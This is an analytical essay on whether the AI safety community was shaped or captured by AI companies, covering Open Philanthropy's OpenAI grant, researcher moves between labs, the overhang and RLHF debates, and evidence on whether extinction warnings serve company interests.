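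Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied a good deal on its technical advisers in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates, but it didn't name the advisers it had asked. If they included Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI employees helped Open Philanthropy decide that OpenAI was worth funding. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships alongside its grants, which made later cases harder for outsiders to spot.

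People in effective altruism still argue about whether the grant was a good idea. One defender thinks it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, because it secured a board seat at a company that became hugely important. Critics think it helped a company that has made the world more dangerous, and some say the personal ties alone should have ruled it out. The money may have mattered less than the endorsement. Open Philanthropy hoped its link with OpenAI would make safety work more respectable, but the link could also make OpenAI more respectable. A young researcher who wondered whether it was wrong to work there could see that the field's main donor had a seat on the board.

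It is unclear how much influence Open Philanthropy gained from its seat on OpenAI's board. A director can vote, ask questions and read documents, which an outside critic cannot. But OpenAI negotiated its 2019 deal with Microsoft during the three-year grant, and if Amodei is right that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, having a director on the board did not preserve the main safeguard in OpenAI's charter. Going by OpenAI's own figures for its early donations, the $30 million grant was perhaps a fifth of what the nonprofit raised, but it was small compared with the billions the founders already thought they needed. Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or to changes in its own thinking. A detailed public account of whether it did either would do more to settle the dispute than anything the two camps have said.

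It is also hard to find a belief that the grant changed. When OpenAI started, it stressed spreading AI widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. The two had therefore come to agree before the grant, and on this point OpenAI seems to have changed its position more than Open Philanthropy did.

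### Three employers

The companies hired from the same small circle. Christiano started writing in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers gather. He was doing serious alignment research by 2013 and later joined OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes in *What just happened?* how moves between labs spread competition. He quotes Sebastian Mallaby's account in *The Infinity Machine* of Irving, who arrived at DeepMind knowing that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times larger than any the public had seen. Irving could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and a colleague started work on DeepMind's first large language model.

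Researchers at the companies often justified what they did by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that this other person was usually another researcher who worried about alignment and used the same excuse. Each may have been right that the others would go ahead, but by acting on that prediction they collectively made it true.

Universities could not compete for these people. According to Transformer, an average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Less than a decade ago, a researcher could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, but training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more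 access than academics do. Everyone in academic AI faces this problem, whether or not they care about existential risk, so alignment researchers were not unusual in moving to companies for computing power.

AI safety researchers were unusual in how much their work overlapped with their private lives. A reporter for Transformer found it hard to imagine a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he would have to vet a stranger. That is a sensible way to fill one post, but when a whole field hires like this, newcomers who disagree with the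 insiders have the hardest time getting in.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks money also helped decide which ideas won in the case of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. He calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and blames the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point more cheerfully in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

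The figures in *A genealogy of AI safety* fit only half of Hendrycks' charge. In AI governance, the money came before the publications. But interpretability got about $1 million in grants and about 37 times the scientific attention that sum would predict, so grantmakers probably did not create the fashion for it. Grant figures leave out salaries, however, and a company can also start a fashion by paying its own interpretability team.

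### What it cost to criticise

Ngo accuses alignment researchers of accepting almost any consequentialist argument (one that justifies an act by its expected effects) for building stronger models or allying with AI companies. He also says they were too afraid of powerful people to object when somebody misused such an argument.

Ngo's best evidence of fear is his own behaviour. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone in the field publicly discussed why it criticised AI companies so little. Adam Shimi wrote one of the few posts on the subject, and when Ngo reread it for his essay, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of the community alienating OpenAI. He also looked for public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's years there and found none, though he says he and most of his own colleagues did no better.

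Few accusations of capture include a named person, a dated act and a confession, as Ngo's account does. But Ngo now condemns the motives he is describing, and people who have changed sides tend to be hard on their former selves. One commenter also pointed out that his contrarian essays have won him a good deal of status, probably more than he had at OpenAI.

Companies could also stop criticism before anyone outside saw it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly worried about how things would look. Staff stopped proposing projects they did not expect to get through. Another former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Review seems to have tightened mostly from about 2022. Jacob Hilton,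 who joined OpenAI in 2018, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure in his early years there.

DeepMind used to discourage talk of existential risk, according to a commenter on *What just happened?* who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018. Researchers who were asked about the subject were supposed to call it science-fiction alarmism and turn to health or climate. The commenter says that changing this took months of internal campaigning, and blames the middle of the organisation, not the top. If the account is accurate, it counts against the view that AI companies promoted fear of extinction from the start to make their products look powerful, because one of the main employers in the field was telling its staff to play that fear down.

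Staying away from the companies also had drawbacks. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies alignment, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 its members saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and published none of them. He wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit also discussed Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for leaving OpenAI and warning the public. He argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined the company, and so nobody would have heard of him.

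The pressure varied. In the same discussion, two people close to the team that runs LessWrong said that among their friends, a job making AI more capable damages a person's reputation.

### The overhang argument

Ngo's main example of a consequentialist argument that could excuse anything is about "overhangs", which are unused stocks of something AI progress needs, such as chips. If chips pile up while researchers neglect software, a later software breakthrough can use them all at once, and AI leaps ahead before anyone has time to study or regulate it. On this argument, it is safer to make progress now, while there are fewer chips, so that later progress is more gradual.

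A small model with invented numbers shows that this can work. In the model, the level of AI is the number of times computing power has doubled plus the number of times software efficiency has doubled. Systems are nearly dangerous at level 10 and dangerous at level 14, and computing power doubles once a year. If researchers also double software efficiency every year from the start, AI climbs two levels a year. If they wait until year 6 and then rush, doubling it three times a year, AI is at level 6 when they begin and climbs four levels a year after that.

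| What happens | Nearly dangerous | Dangerous | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers start early | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Researchers wait, then rush | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| Researchers start early and investors pour money into chips | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

Starting early brings danger forward by a year but doubles the time people have to work with nearly dangerous systems. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research needs such systems could reasonably accept that trade-off.

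But the trade depends on computing power growing at the same pace whatever the researchers do. In the last row of the table, early successes impress investors so much that from year 3 computing power doubles three times a year. Danger then arrives three years sooner than if researchers had waited, and there is no extra time to prepare.

The argument becomes an all-purpose excuse because the person making it chooses which input to treat as fixed. Someone who wants to improve algorithms can say that chips set the limit, and someone who wants more investment can say that ideas do. Ngo quotes Christiano making several such cases. Christiano called low investment in language model agents "dry tinder" that would catch fire later when incentives rose. He thought that avoiding the training method described below would leave people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up abruptly. He also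 preferred a world where training transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion. Each claim may be right if the other inputs stay fixed, but they don't if people act on all the claims at once. Ngo says the supposed limit then becomes whatever some safety researcher has not yet decided to work on.

Sam Altman used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Someone worried about a stock of unused chips should not want more chips, though Altman could have changed his mind. Ngo says he had avoided even considering that Altman's claims might be insincere.

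Several commenters thought Ngo had criticized the wrong version of the argument. They said it was about how fast AI improves once it is already nearly dangerous, and that nobody denied early work brings advanced AI sooner. In their view, early work can slow that later stage because fewer chips exist when it begins, even if AI systems start improving their own software without new hardware. Their logic is right, as the first two rows of the table show. But one of them conceded that impressive demonstrations may attract more money for hardware, which would weaken the argument.

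Events since then look more like the last row. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One commenter, who still considers the matter open, thinks it somewhat likely that AI will begin improving itself just as spending on hardware rises most steeply, which would mean the attempt to use up the overhang came at close to the worst possible time. Another, who used to find the argument extremely convincing, now counts recent events as evidence against it. But nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT, so people who believe the argument can still maintain that the delay would have ended in something worse.

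### Christiano's defence

The training method in dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Alignment researchers at all three companies worked on RLHF, which helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 but does not claim that all such research is good. He wants alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems and to reject the vague assumption that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. Ngo complains that the field stopped making this distinction, so the two agree more on the principle than on how well researchers followed it.

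Commenters disagree about what would have happened if alignment researchers had not developed RLHF. In the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defender of the work argued that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and would have used the method, or something equally good, anyway. The same person admitted a "big miscalculation", saying that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size, so alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and worked on something else. Another commenter guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

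Ngo sides with the critics. He notes that OpenAI's human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one without it that was more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes objected that the result probably exaggerates the effect, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please raters of just this kind. Ngo first thought this changed little, but later accepted that it might lower the figure a lot. He also withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an important paper on how models improve with size, after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. These public corrections make Ngo a more credible source, but they also show that his first version made some people look more reckless than they were.

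Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, gave the fullest reply. He agreed that the arguments about overhangs look bad or half-baked in hindsight. He also said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he would have to reconsider his career if those choices had made things worse. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had. He argued that many of the most obvious faults of AI products are alignment problems, so any progress on alignment will help to sell AI, and the sales alone don't prove that the work did harm. He added that things could be much worse. For example, today's models reason in text that people can read, and they mostly don't cause the havoc they could. Marks's employer has a large stake in the answer, though he also advised people who want to improve the world against joining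 an AI company just to help it win.

Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that his real objection is to how people reason. He wants the community to treat any argument that relies on such guesses as a rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A commenter answered that a rule this strict would demand too much conformity and exclude too much good work. The rule would also limit Ngo's own case, because he cannot say that the alignment researchers did harm without some view of what would have happened otherwise. He admits that he is not confident they did harm, but he can still make the narrower charge that they believed what suited them.

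### A community that reproduces its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how the AI safety community produces what it regards as knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people concerned with existential risk, had merged into one community with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and brought its ideas with them.

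A student might join a campus group, read the recommended books, get advice on a career in AI safety and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forums. Nobody pays her to hold an opinion. The study explains well how a belief can spread and last without a company behind it, but any scientific field trains its recruits in a similar way. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community, not to compare it with others, so their study doesn't show whether it is more closed than most.

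In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a second big donor alongside Open Philanthropy. He committed large sums to AI safety and related causes through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year. The community carried on without his money, so its beliefs evidently did not depend on it, though Open Philanthropy was still funding the field.

While still working at OpenAI, Ngo had made the broader claim that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to give jobs and grants to people who share its worries. He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel great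 urgency and focus on elites. He argued that outsiders judge by who ends up with the power, and that they push back. He advised the community to inform the public and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already share its concerns.

Readers first objected that Ngo had not mentioned that he worked at OpenAI, which was seeking more power than perhaps any company in history. He added a disclaimer. One critic did not doubt his sincerity but suspected that he still worked there partly because he was the kind of person whose honest beliefs tended to suit the company. Ngo later said much the same about his colleagues.

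Others doubted the comparison, because environmentalists had also sought to reorganise society, courted elites and warned that time was running out, and nobody had measured which movement wanted power more. Defenders of the comparison pointed to MIRI, which had discussed using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI would have been seeking extraordinary power if it wanted to do this itself, but would have gained very little by asking its government to do it. People who had followed MIRI for years disagreed about which it had intended.

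### Did the belief come first?

The main alternative to capture is that people who already feared AGI, some of whom had money, found one another, so nobody needed to pay them to believe in the risk. Much of the record fits this explanation. Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he helped found DeepMind. Amodei and Christiano took the subject seriously years before anyone could get rich from it. Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI partly because OpenAI's leaders seemed to share its values.

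This explains less about what they came to think of the companies. Someone who fears AGI might join a leading AI company, campaign against it or do mathematics elsewhere. The companies could pay people only for the first, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for a position close to a company. Over several years, the people who joined became the field's most visible experts, even if none of them changed their mind.

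Honest disagreement may account for much of the rest. Some researchers expect AI systems to do most of the alignment work eventually, which gives them less reason to regret making AI more capable. Ngo's critics also offer a simpler explanation for why the field sped AI up more than it made AI safe, which is that making AI more capable was easier. If so, people with no personal stake might have got the same result.

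Some acts from the period are hard to explain by self-interest. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back because it feared speeding up the AI race. One commenter on *What just happened?* wanted to hear this from someone with less at stake, but Ngo accepts it and gives the company credit. If it is true, Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first with the public on principle. Anthropic later began to advance the state of the art itself, and Ngo writes that no employee publicly resigned over the change.

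## 2023: extinction warnings and the dispute over who gains from them

In the spring of 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of the leading AI companies began warning legislators and the public that their technology could be catastrophic. Only a few years earlier, DeepMind had told its researchers to call such talk science fiction, according to one former employee.

On 16 May, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said his worst fear was that AI developers would "cause significant harm to the world". He proposed a new federal agency that would license work on AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences.

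Two weeks later Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also signed. Both had helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Other academics signed too, along with politicians and philanthropists.

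The European Union was meanwhile negotiating its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on the makers of high-risk systems. In late May Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. In June Time magazine reported on documents showing that in 2022, before Altman testified before the Senate, OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. To critics, the company seemed to want regulation in Washington while resisting it in Brussels.

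### What the senators heard

Altman's hearing was the first of six on the oversight of AI that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony to look for beliefs about AI that the participants shared. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped statements of one to six lines into themes.

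She found three claims that industry witnesses often made and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it are upholding American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said he hoped his company's tools would one day help cure cancer, but admitted that the current ones could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Such optimism also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long worried about losing control of AI, told the senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

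Leach's three themes do not include fear of extinction. If the companies gained from these hearings, the idea that AI is unstoppable may have helped them more than the idea that it is deadly.

Leach says that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, ten of sixteen by her count. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and it classes eight as industry, three as both industry and research, and two as former industry. Industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the last two groups are included. The higher figure includes Bengio and a former OpenAI employee who came to give an insider's perspective.

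It is also unclear whether the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons's worry that Chinese AI would spread the Communist Party's values also dates from the first hearing. The senators may have absorbed these ideas over the years from companies, newspapers or each other. To show that the hearings changed their minds, we would need to know what they thought before.

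### Three accusations

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. The list covers most of what critics have alleged since 2023, though readers can't check every item because the paper omits some references to protect individuals. It contains three separate accusations, which people often conflate.

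One theory is that extinction warnings advertise AI companies' products, because a system that could kill everyone must also be powerful enough to do business tasks such as accounting. If this is true, companies that issue warnings should do better than companies that don't, and executives should sound more frightened in public than in private.

Another claim is that the warnings distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, theft of creative work and surveillance. If so, people who hear about extinction would care less about these harms, or legislators would do less about them.

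The last claim is that the warnings lead to rules that keep out rivals. If so, we would expect the companies to press for strict, binding rules and to support them when a legislature drafts them.

The accusations do not fit together well. A company that wants to sell a biased product without interference has little reason to invite oversight by a new federal agency. Someone who makes all three accusations at once can explain anything a company does.

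### Do the warnings sell AI?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a report that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. The extinction warnings became prominent the same year. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the warnings caused the boom. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and also made more people worry about where AI was going.

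The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. (Bill Gates signed too, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020.)

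A company can evidently make a fortune from AI without raising fears about it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

Lovely concludes that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, more of their leaders would join in. This is evidence against the claim that the whole industry is behind the warnings, but weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI or Anthropic is. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and already had customers, whereas a young company that needed billions from investors had more to gain from seeming to have the most important technology in history. One reader of Lovely's article suggested that the executives disagree because their companies have different market strategies.

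The timing counts against the accusation, though not decisively. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. He therefore toned down the warning as his company's sales and fundraising grew. Lovely attributes this to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A defender of the accusation could answer that OpenAI needed the warnings at the start and could drop them once money was coming in.

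What executives say in private is better evidence, because it can't serve as publicity. An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed existential risk with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", told Lovely that the people who talk about it are usually genuinely concerned. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both accounts are the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. But the employee is anonymous, and both witnesses spent years among people who share the worry.

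The accusation is more plausible about recruitment, because a frightened young researcher may decide that joining an AI company is the only responsible thing to do, while a frightened customer may buy from somebody else. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk helps companies hire by making the work sound important. This seems to have worked with OpenAI's superalignment team, which one of its leaders called an effective retention tool.

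### Do they distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial and disputes it. Two political scientists in Zurich tested a claim the editors had made.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the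 style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

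| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
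| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but not consistently less worried about immediate harms. The only effect on worry about immediate harms that is clearly significant after the correction is an increase. One result does fit the idea that the headlines distract people from immediate harms: a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is the largest number in the table and only just misses the conventional threshold for significance. But the same measure did not fall in Study 3, which was larger, so the drop may well have been chance.

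Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. A few headlines did not come close to reversing this ranking. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction stories beforehand, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a few more stories.

The bigger limitation is that a person can worry about two things at once and rate both highly, while a Senate committee with one free afternoon, a foundation with a fixed budget or a newspaper with one reporter on the subject has to choose. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and donors, which Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not. The result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language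 Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes the same distinction.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the institutional version as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

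They find little support for most of it. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, usually by minimising risks, as in tobacco and energy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, since someone who starts worrying about AI for one reason may come to worry about it for others.

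One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Their examples show that legislators kept dealing with present harms. They don't rule out that legislators would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, because interest in all AI issues was growing at the time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. They also accept that the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, which they think natural for an international meeting. People who had hoped to discuss surveillance there could reasonably have seen that emphasis as a distraction.

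The accusation has failed the best test so far of whether it holds for what the public cares about, but it remains open for governments and funders. Researchers could settle that question by comparing legislatures or foundations that heard a great deal about extinction with similar ones that heard little.

### Do they win rules that keep out rivals?

This accusation applies Stigler's version of regulatory capture to AI. In an invented example, a licence might cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That would be 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 40% of the budget of a challenger with $50 million.

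Altman's proposal addressed this by requiring licences only above a threshold. He told the senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. A small company would then need no licence until it became a serious rival to OpenAI, when it would need permission to compete. But somebody who thinks that only the most powerful systems are dangerous would put the threshold in the same place, so we can infer little about Altman's motives from the proposal's design.

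Companies' responses to binding legislation are more informative. OpenAI asked European officials for lighter treatment. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would not normally campaign against the first lawmakers to propose it. It might object to the bill's design or prefer federal rules to Californian ones, but the simpler reading is that these companies did not want to be regulated.

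AI companies did not all ask for the same thing either. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a licence to develop it. At least one executive with a great deal of money at stake had thought that extinction warnings would bring the wrong kind of regulation. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his talk of AI risk, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

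Bristow and colleagues describe a subtler version of the accusation, which fits the record better. Companies can ask for regulation of future systems that might end the world, and so appear to welcome oversight while avoiding rules for the products they already sell. OpenAI's conduct matches this closely. It asked Washington to license AI more powerful than anything it had released, and asked Brussels not to class its existing general-purpose models as high-risk.

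An innocent explanation also fits. A person who believes that GPT-3 is harmless and that its distant successors may be lethal would make both requests in good faith. We would need internal documents to tell the two explanations apart, such as a memo that recommends talking about future risks to reduce pressure on current products. Either way, OpenAI would get praise for its candour now and bear the burden later, if at all.

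### Alexander's reply

The fullest defence of the warnings came three years later, after company leaders had begun to say AI development should slow down. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three accusations "clearly false". Alexander writes one of the most widely read blogs in the AI safety community and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, so he has friends on one side of this dispute. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives said the same things before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

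He bases the first point on a survey by AI Impacts, a group that has asked AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. The group surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. Most of them, according to Alexander, were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. About 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

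AI Impacts carried out the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to the Czech news site smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18%. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible but a guess.

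Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. Suppose half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share in the field would be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would be a quarter. Even a bias that strong would leave a large minority of the field seriously worried, which is enough to refute the claim that only company executives take the risk seriously.

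Self-selection can be far stronger in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the discussion, their median answer to a very similar question was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts describes its own survey as being about progress in AI generally, which should attract a more mixed group. For the previous edition, which had a response rate of about 15%, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares how readily different groups responded. Such checks can show whether, say, one region is missing, but not what people who never opened the email think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also says that small differences in wording change the answers, which is why the survey asks some questions in several forms.

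By December 2024 every AI researcher had heard the companies' warnings, so agreement with them might be a result of the warnings. Older editions of the survey help test this. Hoes and Gilardi cite one published in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI, in which the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the median was still 5%, with a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. The wording had changed since 2018, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the worry came before the publicity and that the publicity of 2023 did little to raise it. The median doubled in the following 14 months, which may have been because of better AI or louder warnings.

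The survey does not quite support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no figure for company employees asked the same question. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at no less than 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

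Of the experts Alexander names, Bengio never worked for a leading AI company. Hinton's independence is less clear, because Google employed him until 2023, though he left so that he could speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well. These sacrifices are strong evidence that their worry is sincere. But Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, whom Alexander also lists, belong to a small circle of people who shared employers, funders and sometimes houses. Although the companies do not pay them, they are not independent of the community whose beliefs are in question. Despite its faults, the survey is better evidence on this point because it reached far beyond that circle.

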